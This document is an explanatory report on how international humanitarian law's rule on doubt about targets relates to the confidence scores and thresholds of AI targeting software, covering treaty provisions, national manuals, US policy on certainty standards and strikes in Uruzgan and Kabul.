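# Legal Doubt and Probability Thresholds in AI Targeting

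## The rules on doubt and the scores that targeting systems produce

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of war, permits attacks on military targets and forbids attacks on civilians and their property. An attacker in doubt about a target must treat it as civilian, but the law does not specify how much doubt triggers this rule. Armed forces now use software to find targets, and this software commonly gives each target it identifies a numerical score.

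Suppose a program of this kind scans drone video of a town and marks a warehouse near the railway as a military store, with a confidence score of 0.87. An officer must decide whether to approve a strike. The score leaves some uncertainty, but officers in war are rarely certain, so the officer has to judge whether the remaining 0.13 amounts to "doubt" in the legal sense. The program displays only buildings that score above 0.80, and whoever chose that threshold may already have settled part of that question.

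### The treaty rules and whom they bind

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I (AP I), a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949.

| Provision of AP I | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Article 48 | The parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives. They may direct operations only against military objectives. |
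| Article 50(1) | A civilian is anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to certain similar groups. In case of doubt, a person counts as a civilian. |
| Article 52(2) | An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. |
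| Article 52(3) | In case of doubt whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship, is making such a contribution, the attacker must presume that it is not. |
| Article 57(1) | Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects. |
| Article 57(2)(a)(i) | Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that no other rule protects it. |
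| Article 57(2)(b) | Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. |

Articles 50(1) and 52(3) of AP I together form the doubt rule. Article 52(3) does not list warehouses among its examples, but Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, consider it self-evident that doubt can also bar attacks on objects outside that article. They also point out that neither AP I nor its official commentary specifies how much doubt forbids an attack, a question lawyers still dispute.

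As a treaty, AP I binds only the states that join it. According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. AP I therefore binds Russia and Ukraine, which are both parties, in their war, but not the United States, Israel or Iran in the war they were fighting in 2026.

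States outside the treaty still have duties under customary law, which grows out of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. Distinction and the definition of a military objective are customary law in both wars between states and civil wars, according to Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (2026). The doubt rule's customary status is more disputed. In the 2015 edition of its Law of War Manual, the US Department of Defense denied that custom contained any presumption of civilian status, according to a commentary in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) series. The department revised the manual in 2023 and, in a passage quoted in another post in that series, now instructs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

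For the officer's warehouse, most of the difficulty lies in Article 52(2). No warehouse is military by nature, so its status depends mainly on its use (what it does now) or its purpose (what the enemy intends to do with it). In July 2026 Ukrainian drones struck two warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, and killed eight employees. President Zelensky said the sites supplied components for drones and navigation equipment. Under the analysis in the Just Security primer, a warehouse that regularly passed such parts to the military would meet the first half of the definition. One that merely stocked off-the-shelf electronics that the military might one day buy would remain civilian, though the two could look identical from the air.

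According to the same primer, an attacker has to assess each object separately, so a finding about one warehouse does not settle the status of the next. The primer adds that a store becomes civilian again if the enemy has emptied it and there is no sign that the enemy will return. A score that a program computed from Tuesday's video is therefore evidence of the building's status on Tuesday and may not hold later. Even a correct label of "military store" covers only the first half of Article 52(2), because someone must still judge whether destroying the building would bring a definite military advantage.

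### People who may or may not be fighting

Members of the enemy's armed forces are generally lawful targets. Civilians are not, "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", in the words of Article 51(3). The treaty leaves that phrase undefined. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes and interprets IHL, proposed a test in 2009. Under the ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, an act counts only if it meets all of these conditions:

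- It is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
- A direct causal link connects the act, or a military operation of which it is an integral part, to that harm.
- The person's act is specifically designed to cause the harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another.

Preparing for the act and travelling to and from it count as part of it. In civil wars, the ICRC would also allow attacks at any time on members of an armed group who have a "continuous combat function", meaning their lasting role is to fight. Many states and commentators, including Schmitt and Schauss, reject that limit and regard every member of such a group as a target.

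Schmitt and Schauss also describe how doubt arises in practice. A man digging a hole beside a road may or may not be planting a bomb. A man carrying a rifle towards an insurgent camp may belong to the group or may be armed because he fears robbers. A sharper camera does not resolve either case, because the doubt is about the man's intent, not his actions. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, similarly writes that an observer applying the ICRC test can see the harm and the causal link, but that the link to one side of the conflict depends heavily on intent. Vestner expects armed forces to use software to infer intent from behaviour by comparing sensor data with a "target profile", a stored pattern that represents a type of target. That is a forecast, although the United States has already carried out "signature strikes", attacks on people whose identity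 it did not know but whose activities fitted a pattern.

### Three questions about one strike

Arguments about targeting software often conflate three separate legal questions. Distinction concerns whether the target is lawful. Precaution, in the sense most relevant here, concerns whether the attacker has done enough to find out. Proportionality applies when the target is lawful but civilians are nearby. Article 51(5)(b) of AP I forbids an attack if the expected harm to them would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

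The answers can differ. Even if the warehouse is full of shells, the officer may breach the duty of precaution by ignoring a drone overhead that could have checked it in ten minutes. The officer may also make every feasible check and remain unsure. If the warehouse is not a military objective, the attack is unlawful however few people it would hurt. The score of 0.87 bears directly only on distinction and carries no information about which checks are still possible or who lives nearby.

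Officers also act under rules of engagement (ROE), a state's orders to its troops on when they may use force. ROE cannot authorise what the law forbids, but they may be stricter than the law for reasons of policy or strategy. A state might require a general's approval for any strike within 200 metres of a school, although no treaty does. It could also include a minimum score for a targeting program in its ROE without claiming that the law sets the same threshold.

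### Software that recommends and weapons that select

A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets for a human to approve. One military program that Vestner lists is Project Maven, a US effort that uses computer vision to detect, classify and track objects in video. An autonomous weapon system (AWS), by contrast, is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...", according to the US definition quoted in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, an exploding drone that can reportedly do this. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update, within 90 days, the directive that contains the US definition.

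The same hardware could be a decision-support system or an AWS, depending on the orders governing its use. The same article reports that the Altius drones of the US company Anduril can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each target. In the warehouse example, the minimum score determines which buildings the officer sees if the system is decision support, but it can determine which buildings the weapon hits if the system is an AWS.

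### How a score becomes a recommendation

The score comes from a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. In a typical design, developers train it on thousands of images that people have labelled "military store" or "other building", and adjust its internal weights until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. When a new image arrives, the program converts the pixels into numbers, combines them with the weights and produces a single value, *z*. The more the image resembles the stores in the training set, the higher *z* is. A standard formula then squeezes *z* into the range from 0 to 1:

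*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A *z* of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a *z* of 1.9 gives 0.87, and a *z* of 4 gives 0.98. The formula does not guarantee that 87 of every 100 buildings scored 0.87 are military stores, even though the score looks like a probability.

The program recommends a building when its score, *s*, is at least as high as a threshold, *t*. There is a threshold even if the developers never discuss one. If they let the program pick the more likely of two labels, *t* is 0.5. If the program ranks every building and the analysts have time for only forty, the threshold is the fortieth building's score, which changes from day to day with the workload. If the screen shows all the buildings with their scores, each officer applies a personal cut-off, which may change from shift to shift.

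At any threshold, the program can recommend an ordinary building (a false positive) or miss a military store (a false negative). The figures below are from an invented test on 200 buildings whose use the testers know, 100 of them military stores and 100 ordinary, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Ordinary buildings recommended | Military stores missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 18 |
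| 0.90 | 2 | 31 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 64 |

The officer's warehouse is on the list at a threshold of 0.80 but not at 0.90, although nothing about the building has changed. A higher threshold spares more ordinary buildings, but it also spares more weapons stores, whose contents may later kill soldiers or civilians. The developers would need better images or a better classifier to reduce both errors at once. The zero in the last row doesn't guarantee that the system will never list an ordinary building, since it is based on only 100 of them. In a city with 50,000 ordinary buildings, an error rate of one in a thousand would put 50 on the list.

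The doubt rule requires an attacker in doubt to hold back, so it gives priority to avoiding strikes on houses mistaken for military stores. It does not settle how many missed stores are acceptable for each house spared, but anyone who picks a threshold accepts some number, knowingly or not.

Vestner argues that states using such software will have to convert the law's qualitative judgements into numbers. Statistical certainty at levels fixed in advance would then probably replace the present standard, which is what a reasonable commander would conclude in good faith. Vestner notes that Human Rights Watch and others have argued that nobody can quantify the targeting rules and that humans must therefore keep making the decisions. Schmitt and Schauss use formulae in their account of uncertainty to show how the factors in a decision depend on one another, but they decline to name a threshold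 and warn against treating the formulae as mechanical calculations.

The disagreement is about whether legal doubt can be expressed as a number, and whether it should be. It may not be possible, because some doubt is about what a blurred image shows and some is about what a man with a shovel intends. A published number would give commanders, courts and critics something definite to test, but it would also mean that a state had decided how often it was prepared to be wrong before looking at any particular building.

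## How much doubt forbids an attack

The doubt rule dates from a diplomatic conference in Geneva that ran from 1974 to 1977. The delegates did not settle how much doubt bars an attack, and they rejected two amendments that would have narrowed the question. According to the conference records that Schmitt and Schauss cite, Australia proposed that a person whose status was in doubt should count as a civilian "until his status is otherwise established". Belgium and the United Kingdom wanted the protection to last until there were "reasonable grounds for supposing that he is about to commit a hostile act".

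Under the Belgian and British version, soldiers would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that a person of doubtful status was about to commit a hostile act before they could attack him. A man of doubtful status asleep near an insurgent camp would therefore have kept his protection. The Australian version would have required someone to establish the man's status, without specifying how much certainty was needed. Some delegates wanted a more precise rule that an ordinary soldier could understand, while others were content with the draft. In the end they changed only one word, replacing the draft's presumption that a doubtful person was a civilian with a rule that such a person "shall be considered" one.

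The recorded reason for the change was to avoid confusion with the separate presumption that captured fighters are prisoners of war. Michael Bothe, Karl Josef Partsch and Waldemar Solf, who attended the conference and later wrote a commentary on the treaty, thought "considered" meant the same as the word it replaced. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, disagree in their post for the Lieber Institute. They argue that a presumption about prisoners leads to a tribunal, with burdens and standards of proof, but a soldier under fire has no tribunal. They therefore take "considered" to mean a looser and less legal way of resolving doubt. The recorded reason is compatible with either reading, and neither specifies how much doubt forbids an attack.

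The delegates kept "presumed" in the rule for objects, which Sweden had proposed. Some delegations wanted an exception for "contact zones", where opposing troops face each other. They argued that without one, soldiers would run too great a risk and would ignore the rule. The conference refused the exception, although its rapporteur warned against a provision "unlikely to be lived up to". Nasu and Watts point out that the rule covers only objects that normally serve civilians, and only doubt about their present use. It applies when an attacker is unsure whether a house is storing shells tonight, but not when the question is whether the enemy means to move shells in next week.

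The ICRC's official commentary adds that a person of doubtful status remains a civilian "until further information is available". Its commentary on the 1973 draft was slightly more specific, limiting the presumption to people who looked and behaved as one would expect of civilians. This test is more useful for judging a man carrying a rocket launcher than one carrying something ambiguous, such as a spade.

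### The standards on offer

States and groups of experts have since tried to fill the gap with words. The main candidates are these.

| Standard | Where it comes from | When the attack may go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any doubt | AP I, read literally | No doubt remains |
| Substantial doubt | UK declaration on joining AP I (1998) and UK military manual (2004) | The commander has assessed the information from all available sources and no substantial doubt remains |
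| Reasonable attacker | Manual on air and missile warfare by experts in a Harvard research programme (2009) | The doubt would not make a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances hold back |
| Reasonable grounds | Tallinn Manual 2.0, by experts on cyber operations (2017), for objects | A careful assessment gives reasonable grounds to conclude that a civilian object is in military use |
| Achievable certainty | ICRC guidance on direct participation (2009) | The attacker is as certain as the circumstances reasonably allow |

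The man digging beside a road is a good test of them. In this invented version, it is dusk, and a drone crew can see a spade and a sack but no weapon. Insurgents have buried two bombs on this stretch in the past month, but farmers also clear an irrigation ditch along the verge in the evenings. A convoy will pass in forty minutes and would stop if someone radioed it. The crew thinks there is a 75% chance that the man is planting a bomb, which would make him a lawful target because he would be taking a direct part in hostilities. If he is clearing the ditch, he is a civilian.

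Under "any doubt", the crew may not fire, because a one-in-four chance of killing a farmer is some doubt. Even if the crew saw the man lower a metal cylinder into the hole, some doubt would remain, since the cylinder might be a length of pipe. This is why hardly anyone defends the literal reading. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department’s Law of War*, writes that no authority or scholar now claims that any doubt at all prevents an attack. Schmitt and Schauss think such a claim would contradict how states have acted for as long as the principle of distinction has existed.

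The treaty's literal wording still appears in official texts. Arthur van Coller, a South African law professor, compiled national manuals' versions of the rule in a post for the Lieber Institute, and most of them follow the treaty closely. The Russian and Ukrainian manuals both provide that a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered a civilian". The Australian and Dutch manuals give the person the benefit of the doubt, the Dutch one "pending proof to the contrary". The Special Court for Sierra Leone even used the phrase "any doubt" in *Fofana and Kondewa*. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers US Israel Iran and the Laws of War* (2026) restates the rule for objects as a duty that arises "where there is doubt". A drone crew could not tell from these texts whether a one-in-four chance that a target is civilian is enough to forbid an attack.

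The British standard requires the doubt to be "substantial". Many people would call a one-in-four chance substantial, and on that view the crew has to hold fire. But the UK manual adds that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops or "preserve the military situation", and France made a similar declaration when it joined the treaty in 2001. Schmitt and Schauss conclude that military factors therefore help to determine whether a doubt is substantial. With forty minutes in hand, the caveat should carry little weight, since a radio call protects the convoy as well as a missile does. If the radio is dead and the lead truck is already coming round the bend, the caveat carries a great deal of weight, even though the odds that the man is a farmer are the same.

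The air and missile warfare manual rules out an attack when the doubt would "cause a reasonable attacker in the same or similar circumstances to abstain". With the convoy still far off, a reasonable crew would probably stop the attack and keep watching. The definition is nearly circular, because a reasonable attacker is one who abstains when the doubt is too great. A court can still use it by asking experienced officers what they would have done, even if they disagree about particulars. It is less useful to a programmer who needs a value for *t*.

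The Tallinn Manual accepts the civilian presumption for persons as customary law but calls the level of doubt that triggers it "unsettled". It reports no agreement that any presumption exists for objects, and uses a test of reasonable grounds instead. Suppose the crew turns its camera on a pump house in the next field, where it suspects the bombs are stored. Two discoveries nearby and a man carrying a sack out of the door might well be reasonable grounds for thinking so, but a working pump and a farmer's bicycle might be reasonable grounds for thinking the opposite. The test does not settle whether the evidence for military use has to outweigh the evidence against it. The air and missile manual, which uses the same phrase for objects, at least requires grounds to believe that the building "has become and remains" a military objective, so proof that bombs were there last week would not be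 enough.

The ICRC's guidance ties the standard to "the level of certainty that can reasonably be achieved in the circumstances". The relevant circumstances are the intelligence available, the urgency, and the harm that a mistake would probably do to the attacker's own forces or to protected people. This is the most practical of the tests for the drone crew, which can achieve more certainty in forty minutes and so must do so. The test is harder to apply when little certainty is achievable. A force with one old drone and no informants can reasonably achieve less than a force with ten drones, so the standard could be read as allowing it to attack on weaker evidence. The harm that a mistake would do counts against this, but the guidance does not explain how to weigh the two. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law cautions more bluntly: "One cannot automatically attack anyone who might appear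 dubious."

Norway's manual, as Nasu and Watts summarise it, calls for weighing the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking. Nigeria's calls for stopping and searching doubtful objects. Neither manual quantifies how much doubt forbids an attack, though a search would reduce the doubt.

### What judges have added

In 2003 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops had sniped at and shelled civilians in besieged Sarajevo. The trial judges held that nobody may attack a person when it is "not reasonable to believe", from the attacker's position and with the attacker's information, that the person is a combatant. Michael Schmitt quotes the passage in a separate post for the Lieber Institute to support a standard of reasonableness, and it resembles the air and missile manual's test. Under the judges'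 rule, a crew could lawfully fire if it reasonably mistook the farmer for a bomber, but not on a whim, even if the man turned out to be a bomber.

Doubt about whether the man with the spade is a civilian protects him from attack. In a criminal trial such as *Galić*, doubt protects the accused, because prosecutors have to prove that the victim was a civilian and that the accused had the guilty state of mind. A soldier can therefore ignore the doubt rule and still be acquitted. Criminal judgments are useful evidence of what the rule means, but an acquittal does not show that the soldier was certain enough to fire.

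Israel's Supreme Court addressed the question outside a criminal trial in *Public Committee Against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel*, decided in December 2006. The case concerned the state's policy of killing members of armed groups, whom the court regarded as civilians taking a direct part in hostilities. Israel is not a party to AP I, so the court relied on customary law. It required thoroughly verified information about the target's identity and activity, placed a heavy burden on the army, and called for careful verification in cases of doubt. It also required the army to prefer a less harmful means, such as arrest, where one was available, and required an independent investigation after each attack.

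That is more demanding in tone than *Galić*, and it concerns a different kind of decision. Planners of a targeted killing may have months to verify a name, whereas the drone crew has forty minutes and no name. The judgment set no measure of "thoroughly" either. In *Like Playing Whack-A-Mole Without a Mallet*, Maxwell, a US Army lawyer, attributes the preference for arrest to the law enforcement tradition and argues that, in war, a person's pattern of conduct should be able to rebut the presumption of civilian status. On that approach, a month of film showing the same man burying objects at night would count for much more than one evening's digging.

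### The American reversal

The United States denied for years that the law contained a presumption of civilian status. The 2016 edition of its Law of War Manual also rejected any rule "inhibiting commanders" from acting on the information they had in doubtful cases. As Nasu and Watts explain, the manual argued that a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and would put more civilians at risk by encouraging fighters to hide among them. W. Hays Parks, a Pentagon lawyer who contributed heavily to the manual's drafts, had complained that the treaty rule put the whole burden on the attacking side.

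Even then, US practice did not quite match the denial. In 1999, the United States joined a treaty on mines and booby traps that contains the same presumption for objects as Article 52(3). A 2019 handbook for the Army and Marine Corps told troops to treat people and objects as civilian when in doubt, though it described this practice as stricter than the law required.

In 2016, Schmitt, Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman asked the department to recognise a presumption of civilian status if an officer has little or no reason to think that a person is an enemy fighter, if most of the evidence points to civilian status, or if the officer is not "fairly confident" that the person is a lawful target. The crew on the road would pass the second test because it thinks a bomb is more likely than not. It is debatable whether odds of three to one make an officer "fairly confident". In 2022, Ryan Goodman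 argued in Just Security's *Clear Error in the Defense Department’s Law of War Manual* that the denial rested on basic legal mistakes, and in February 2023 two members of Congress wrote to the department to demand that it state the presumption clearly.

The Department of Defense changed its position on 31 July 2023. *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, its announcement, called the presumption a "legal duty" but added that the law does not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance". The manual also allows commanders to attack "even if they have some doubt", so long as they decide in good faith on the information available, take feasible precautions to verify the target, and have an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective. What is reasonable depends on circumstances such as the time and resources available, the danger to civilians if the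 decision is wrong, the danger to friendly forces and the military advantage expected. According to the manual, the law does not require "a fixed standard of evidence or proof".

Voss compares the two editions and doubts that the amount of evidence required has changed. The old text presumed nothing about an unknown person's status and the new one presumes the person is a civilian, but both require the commander to have information before attacking. Voss still expects the new presumption to protect civilians better, because it may affect how commanders think when they are unsure, but offers no data to support this.

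### The argument over the presumption

Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former army intelligence officer, thinks the revision fails to set a clear standard for judging that a target is military. In a post for the Lieber Institute, he compares it with a criminal trial, where telling jurors that a defendant is presumed innocent means almost nothing unless they also know what it takes to prove guilt. The manual requires good faith, which usually refers to what a person honestly believes. Corn imagines a commander who honestly believes that a target is military when no reasonable commander would, and kills people as a result. The manual leaves unclear whether that commander has broken the law of war, committed manslaughter under US military law, or is excused by honesty. Voss thinks the better reading is that the belief must be both honest and reasonable. Corn replies, in effect, that the drafters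 could have written "reasonable".

Brian Cox, a retired army lawyer, makes the complaint from a legal adviser's point of view in a post for the Lieber Institute. Cox writes that it would be unthinkable to advise troops that they may attack someone about whom they know nothing, or to tell a commander to presume that a target is civilian without being able to explain how certain the commander must be to overcome the presumption. Doubt is almost always present, so the question would come up almost every time. All the serving military lawyers Cox consulted disliked the change, though Cox does not say how many there were. In a second Lieber Institute post, Cox suggests that practitioners should keep the manual's general guidance and ignore the word "presumption".

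Cox prefers the standard in the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Under it, attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attacker does so intentionally, which Cox interprets as requiring awareness that the target is civilian. This standard is clearer, but it is very low if used to decide whether to fire. A crew that thought the odds were three to one that the man was a farmer would still not know that he was one, so if they fired on him they would not commit the crime as Cox describes it. Cox accepts that an attack could breach lesser rules without being a war crime. The doubt rule is most naturally read as one of these, because it guides the decision to attack, whereas the Rome Statute is used afterwards to decide whom to punish.

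Nasu and Watts object to how broadly the presumption applies. The treaty rule applies only when there is doubt, typically because the signs are mixed. The manual's presumption has no such condition, so it seems to require troops to start by treating everyone as civilian and then rebut that presumption. Nasu and Watts argue that this goes further than states bound by AP I have gone. They fear that soldiers will hesitate and that opponents will find it easier to accuse US troops of unlawful killing. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) also argues that the change could endanger civilians as well as soldiers.

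Schmitt welcomed the revision, arguing that in practice an attacker has always had to conclude that a target is military, and that how much doubt the attacker may have matters more than whether lawyers call this a presumption. In Schmitt's view, the attacker must be confident enough in the circumstances, including the target's value and the harm a mistake would do, and no fixed point on a scale can define that confidence. Schmitt concedes that a legalistic word could make troops too cautious, but hopes that training and rules of engagement will prevent this. Michael Meier, an adviser to the US Army on the law of war, defended the revision, saying that it describes what US forces already did and corrects a misstatement of the law. Van Coller also reports the view of Adil Haque, a law professor who wrote before the revision, that the doubt rule may not always have been customary law but states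 now widely accept it as such.

Haque's real disagreement with Nasu and Watts is over whether the rule is customary law. Nasu and Watts call this "unsettled", because so many states have joined AP I that it is hard to tell whether they apply the rule as custom or only because the treaty binds them. In its 2004 appeal judgment in the *Blaškić* case, the tribunal that tried Galić had agreed with Haque's position that the rule is customary, at least for persons. NATO's 2016 targeting doctrine recognised a presumption for objects but not for persons.

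Corn and Schmitt disagree less about the amount of doubt than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both want an attack to be based on objective facts, and neither suggests that good faith alone would justify shooting the man on the road. Both also accept that the facts needed vary with the situation. Corn thinks lawyers can sort situations into grades and attach a standard of proof to each, while Schmitt thinks commanders must judge case by case.

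The 2023 text appears to be still in force in late 2026. In April, *There may be legal basis for striking parts of Iran's electrical grid* (2026) described the manual as "unchanged by Trump 1.0 or 2.0". Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz's Defense of Potential Law of War Violations*, an analysis of US targeting in the Iran war, relied heavily on the manual as the government's own account of the law. The wording may change, however. In March, Pete Hegseth, who heads the renamed Department of War, ordered a "ruthless, no-excuses review" of its legal offices, according to *Hegseth calls for assessment, alignment of DOW legal functions, operations* (Olay, 2026).

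### A floor without a number

Everyone in these arguments accepts that an attacker may not act on speculation. Bothe, Partsch and Solf read that limit into the treaty rule, and the US manual contained it even in the edition that denied any presumption. The limit concerns the kind of evidence as much as the amount. If the drone crew fired only because men on that road sometimes bury bombs, it would be relying on a statistic about the road and would know nothing about this man except that he was there. The spade, the sack and the hole are at least evidence about him. Once the attacker has some real information about the target, the ban on speculation is satisfied, and it doesn't help in choosing between thresholds of one chance in four and one in twenty.

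Above that floor, the standards that go beyond repeating the treaty depend on the situation, and no treaty, national manual, declaration or judgment discussed above states a percentage. The US manual comes closest to ruling one out, by rejecting a fixed standard of proof. Voss doubts that anyone could set specific levels of certainty before an operation begins, because what is reasonable depends so heavily on the facts of the moment. A software threshold is such a level. Suppose a program scored the man on the road at 0.75 and the score could be taken at face value. On most of these standards, the crew would have to wait while the convoy was forty minutes away, but might be allowed to fire once the trucks were on the bend and out of radio contact. With a fixed threshold, he would be on the list in both situations if it were 0.70 and in neither if it were 0.80.

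## Certainty standards in rules of engagement and military practice

Soldiers need a short rule for handling doubt about a target. In Afghanistan and Iraq, the US military used a standard called positive identification (PID), which its rules of engagement defined as "reasonable certainty that a proposed target is a legitimate military target". Ground troops in the 2003 invasion of Iraq carried this definition on a pocket card. They needed PID before opening fire. If they lacked it, they had to ask the next commander up for a decision.

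### Positive identification in Afghanistan and Iraq

Schmitt and Schauss recount that in the Gulf War of 1990–91, pilots could not release a weapon unless they had positively identified the target. For pilots, this mostly meant recognising an object, such as a tank or a bridge. The military extended the standard to ground combat in Afghanistan and Iraq, where troops more often had to identify people.

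Troops can positively identify a person without knowing his name. Under US rules, they may fire on members of a force that their commanders have declared hostile, whatever those members are doing. They may also fire on anyone who commits a hostile act or shows hostile intent. Against the Iraqi army in March 2003, PID usually meant recognising a uniform or a vehicle, but against insurgents in civilian clothes it meant interpreting conduct, as with the man digging beside the road. The definition on the card stayed the same, although it is much easier to be reasonably certain that a vehicle is a tank than to be reasonably certain why a man is digging.

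A strike in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, shows how the standard could go wrong. On 21 February 2010 a Predator drone crew in Nevada followed three vehicles driving towards a US special forces team several miles away. The crew searched the video for rifles, because weapons would help to establish PID. Analysts in Florida watching the same video reported children, and the crew disputed this. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles and killed at least 15 civilians. The army's investigator, Major General Timothy McHale, blamed "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting by the drone crew. The crew had looked much harder for signs that the travellers were fighters than for signs that they were not, and the definition of PID did not require equal effort on both.

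### "Near certainty" and its successors

In May 2013, the Obama administration adopted a stricter standard for strikes on suspected terrorists away from conventional battlefields, in countries such as Yemen and Somalia. The target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible. Officials also needed "near certainty" that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants.

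Three facts can be uncertain in such a strike: whether the named man belongs to the armed group, whether he is the man in the house, and whether civilians, such as his children, are there with him. Each American administration has changed how much certainty it requires about these facts.

| Policy | The person belongs to a targetable group | The target is present | No non-combatant will be hurt |
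|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2013 | No degree of certainty in the public summary | Near certainty | Near certainty |
| Trump, 2017 (in force again since January 2025) | No degree of certainty in the released text | Blacked out; reportedly "reasonable certainty" | Near certainty |
| Biden, 2022 | Near certainty | Partly blacked out | Near certainty |

The White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017) kept the 2013 rule on bystanders. In the released text, the required level of certainty that the target was present is redacted. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* cites reports that this standard fell from "near" to "reasonable" certainty. A Just Security comparison of the policies adds that the 2017 rules no longer required each individual target to pose a continuing, imminent threat, as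 long as the target's group was fighting the United States or posed such a threat.

In 2022 the Biden administration replaced these rules with the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*. It required near certainty that the person targeted belonged to an approved group, which neither earlier policy had publicly required. According to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026), President Trump rescinded the memorandum on 30 January 2025 and restored the 2017 rules, which have been the framework for such strikes since.

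The last two policies also allow exceptions. The 2017 text allows variations "where necessary", and the 2022 text lets the president approve a strike that does not meet the criteria. Neither covers self-defence, so a commander who believes an attack on US troops is imminent can act without near certainty.

None of the released texts defines "near certainty". Another Just Security analysis calls its practical meaning an open question and cites a strike in Somalia that reportedly caused an unexpected casualty although officials had applied the standard. One such case proves little, because if near certainty meant 95%, about one strike in twenty would go wrong even if officials judged every case perfectly. Outsiders would need data on many strikes, including ones that officials called off, to work out how certain officials have had to be in practice.

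### Why policy is not evidence of a legal standard

Schmitt and Schauss argue that these policies do not show that the law itself requires reasonable certainty, or something close to certainty. Strict strike rules would count towards customary law only if states adopted them out of a sense of legal duty, and states have many other reasons for adopting them. They may want to keep an ally's consent or avoid creating new enemies. A government can set a stricter rule for one campaign without accepting that a looser rule in the next would be illegal.

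There is a strong case that near certainty is a stricter standard than the law requires, because the governments concerned have said so. The 2017 policy says the United States often imposes on itself standards "that exceed those required" by the law of armed conflict. The rule on bystanders clearly exceeds them, since proportionality forbids only excessive harm to civilians.

Positive identification (PID) comes closer to a legal standard. The military adopted it to put the principle of distinction into practice, and Schmitt and Schauss agree that an attacker needs a reasonable degree of certainty. But they object to the word "positive" because it suggests a fixed level of proof, while the level the law requires varies with the circumstances. They had taught the rules to American and allied troops and had seen the term cause confusion. They also note that some rules of engagement use PID for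 verification requirements that go beyond the law. The widespread use of PID therefore does not show that armed forces regard any particular degree of certainty as legally binding.

Brian Cox worries that the same confusion can make soldiers too cautious. In a post for the Lieber Institute, he complains of a "COIN hangover", meaning that habits of restraint from counterinsurgency campaigns have survived into training for large wars, where they may not be suitable. If soldiers learn a policy as though it were the law, they may hesitate when the policy no longer applies. Treating policy as law could also put civilians at risk, because a government that expected lawyers to hold it permanently to every cautious rule would have a reason to issue fewer such rules or keep them secret.

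### Kabul, August 2021

The drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 is the best documented case of how people have interpreted "reasonable certainty" in practice. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from the Afghan branch of Islamic State had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. Intelligence reports warned of another attack and mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. Drone operators found a white Corolla near a building they associated with the group and followed it for eight hours. They then fired a missile into the courtyard where it had parked, killing ten civilians, seven of them children.

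General Kenneth McKenzie, who headed US Central Command, acknowledged the mistake on 17 September. He said the strike had not been rushed, and that the team had compared the video with other intelligence until it had "reasonable certainty" that the car posed an imminent threat. The table compares the team's main inferences with what journalists and the military later established.

| What the team observed | What it inferred | What was happening |
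|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla at a suspect building | The driver was working with Islamic State | Zemari Ahmadi was running errands for Nutrition and Education International, a US aid organisation |
| Men loading containers into the car | The containers held explosives | Ahmadi was taking water home |
| The car pulling into a courtyard | A bomber was preparing to attack the airport | Ahmadi had arrived home |
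| A second blast after the missile hit | Explosives in the car had gone off | A gas tank had probably ignited |

The operators saw the car and the containers correctly but misjudged what they meant. A sharper picture might not have helped, and watching for longer did not help much. Aid workers load containers into cars at least as often as bombers do, so seeing the containers should hardly have changed the odds that the driver was a bomber. But the team already suspected the driver and took the containers as confirmation.

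The Pentagon asked Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the Air Force, to review the strike. In November 2021 Said reported no violation of the law, including the law of war, and attributed the deaths to "execution errors, combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". The video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, though Said thought a viewer could easily have missed the child at the time. He recommended that strike teams include people whose job is to challenge the prevailing interpretation. In December the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone.

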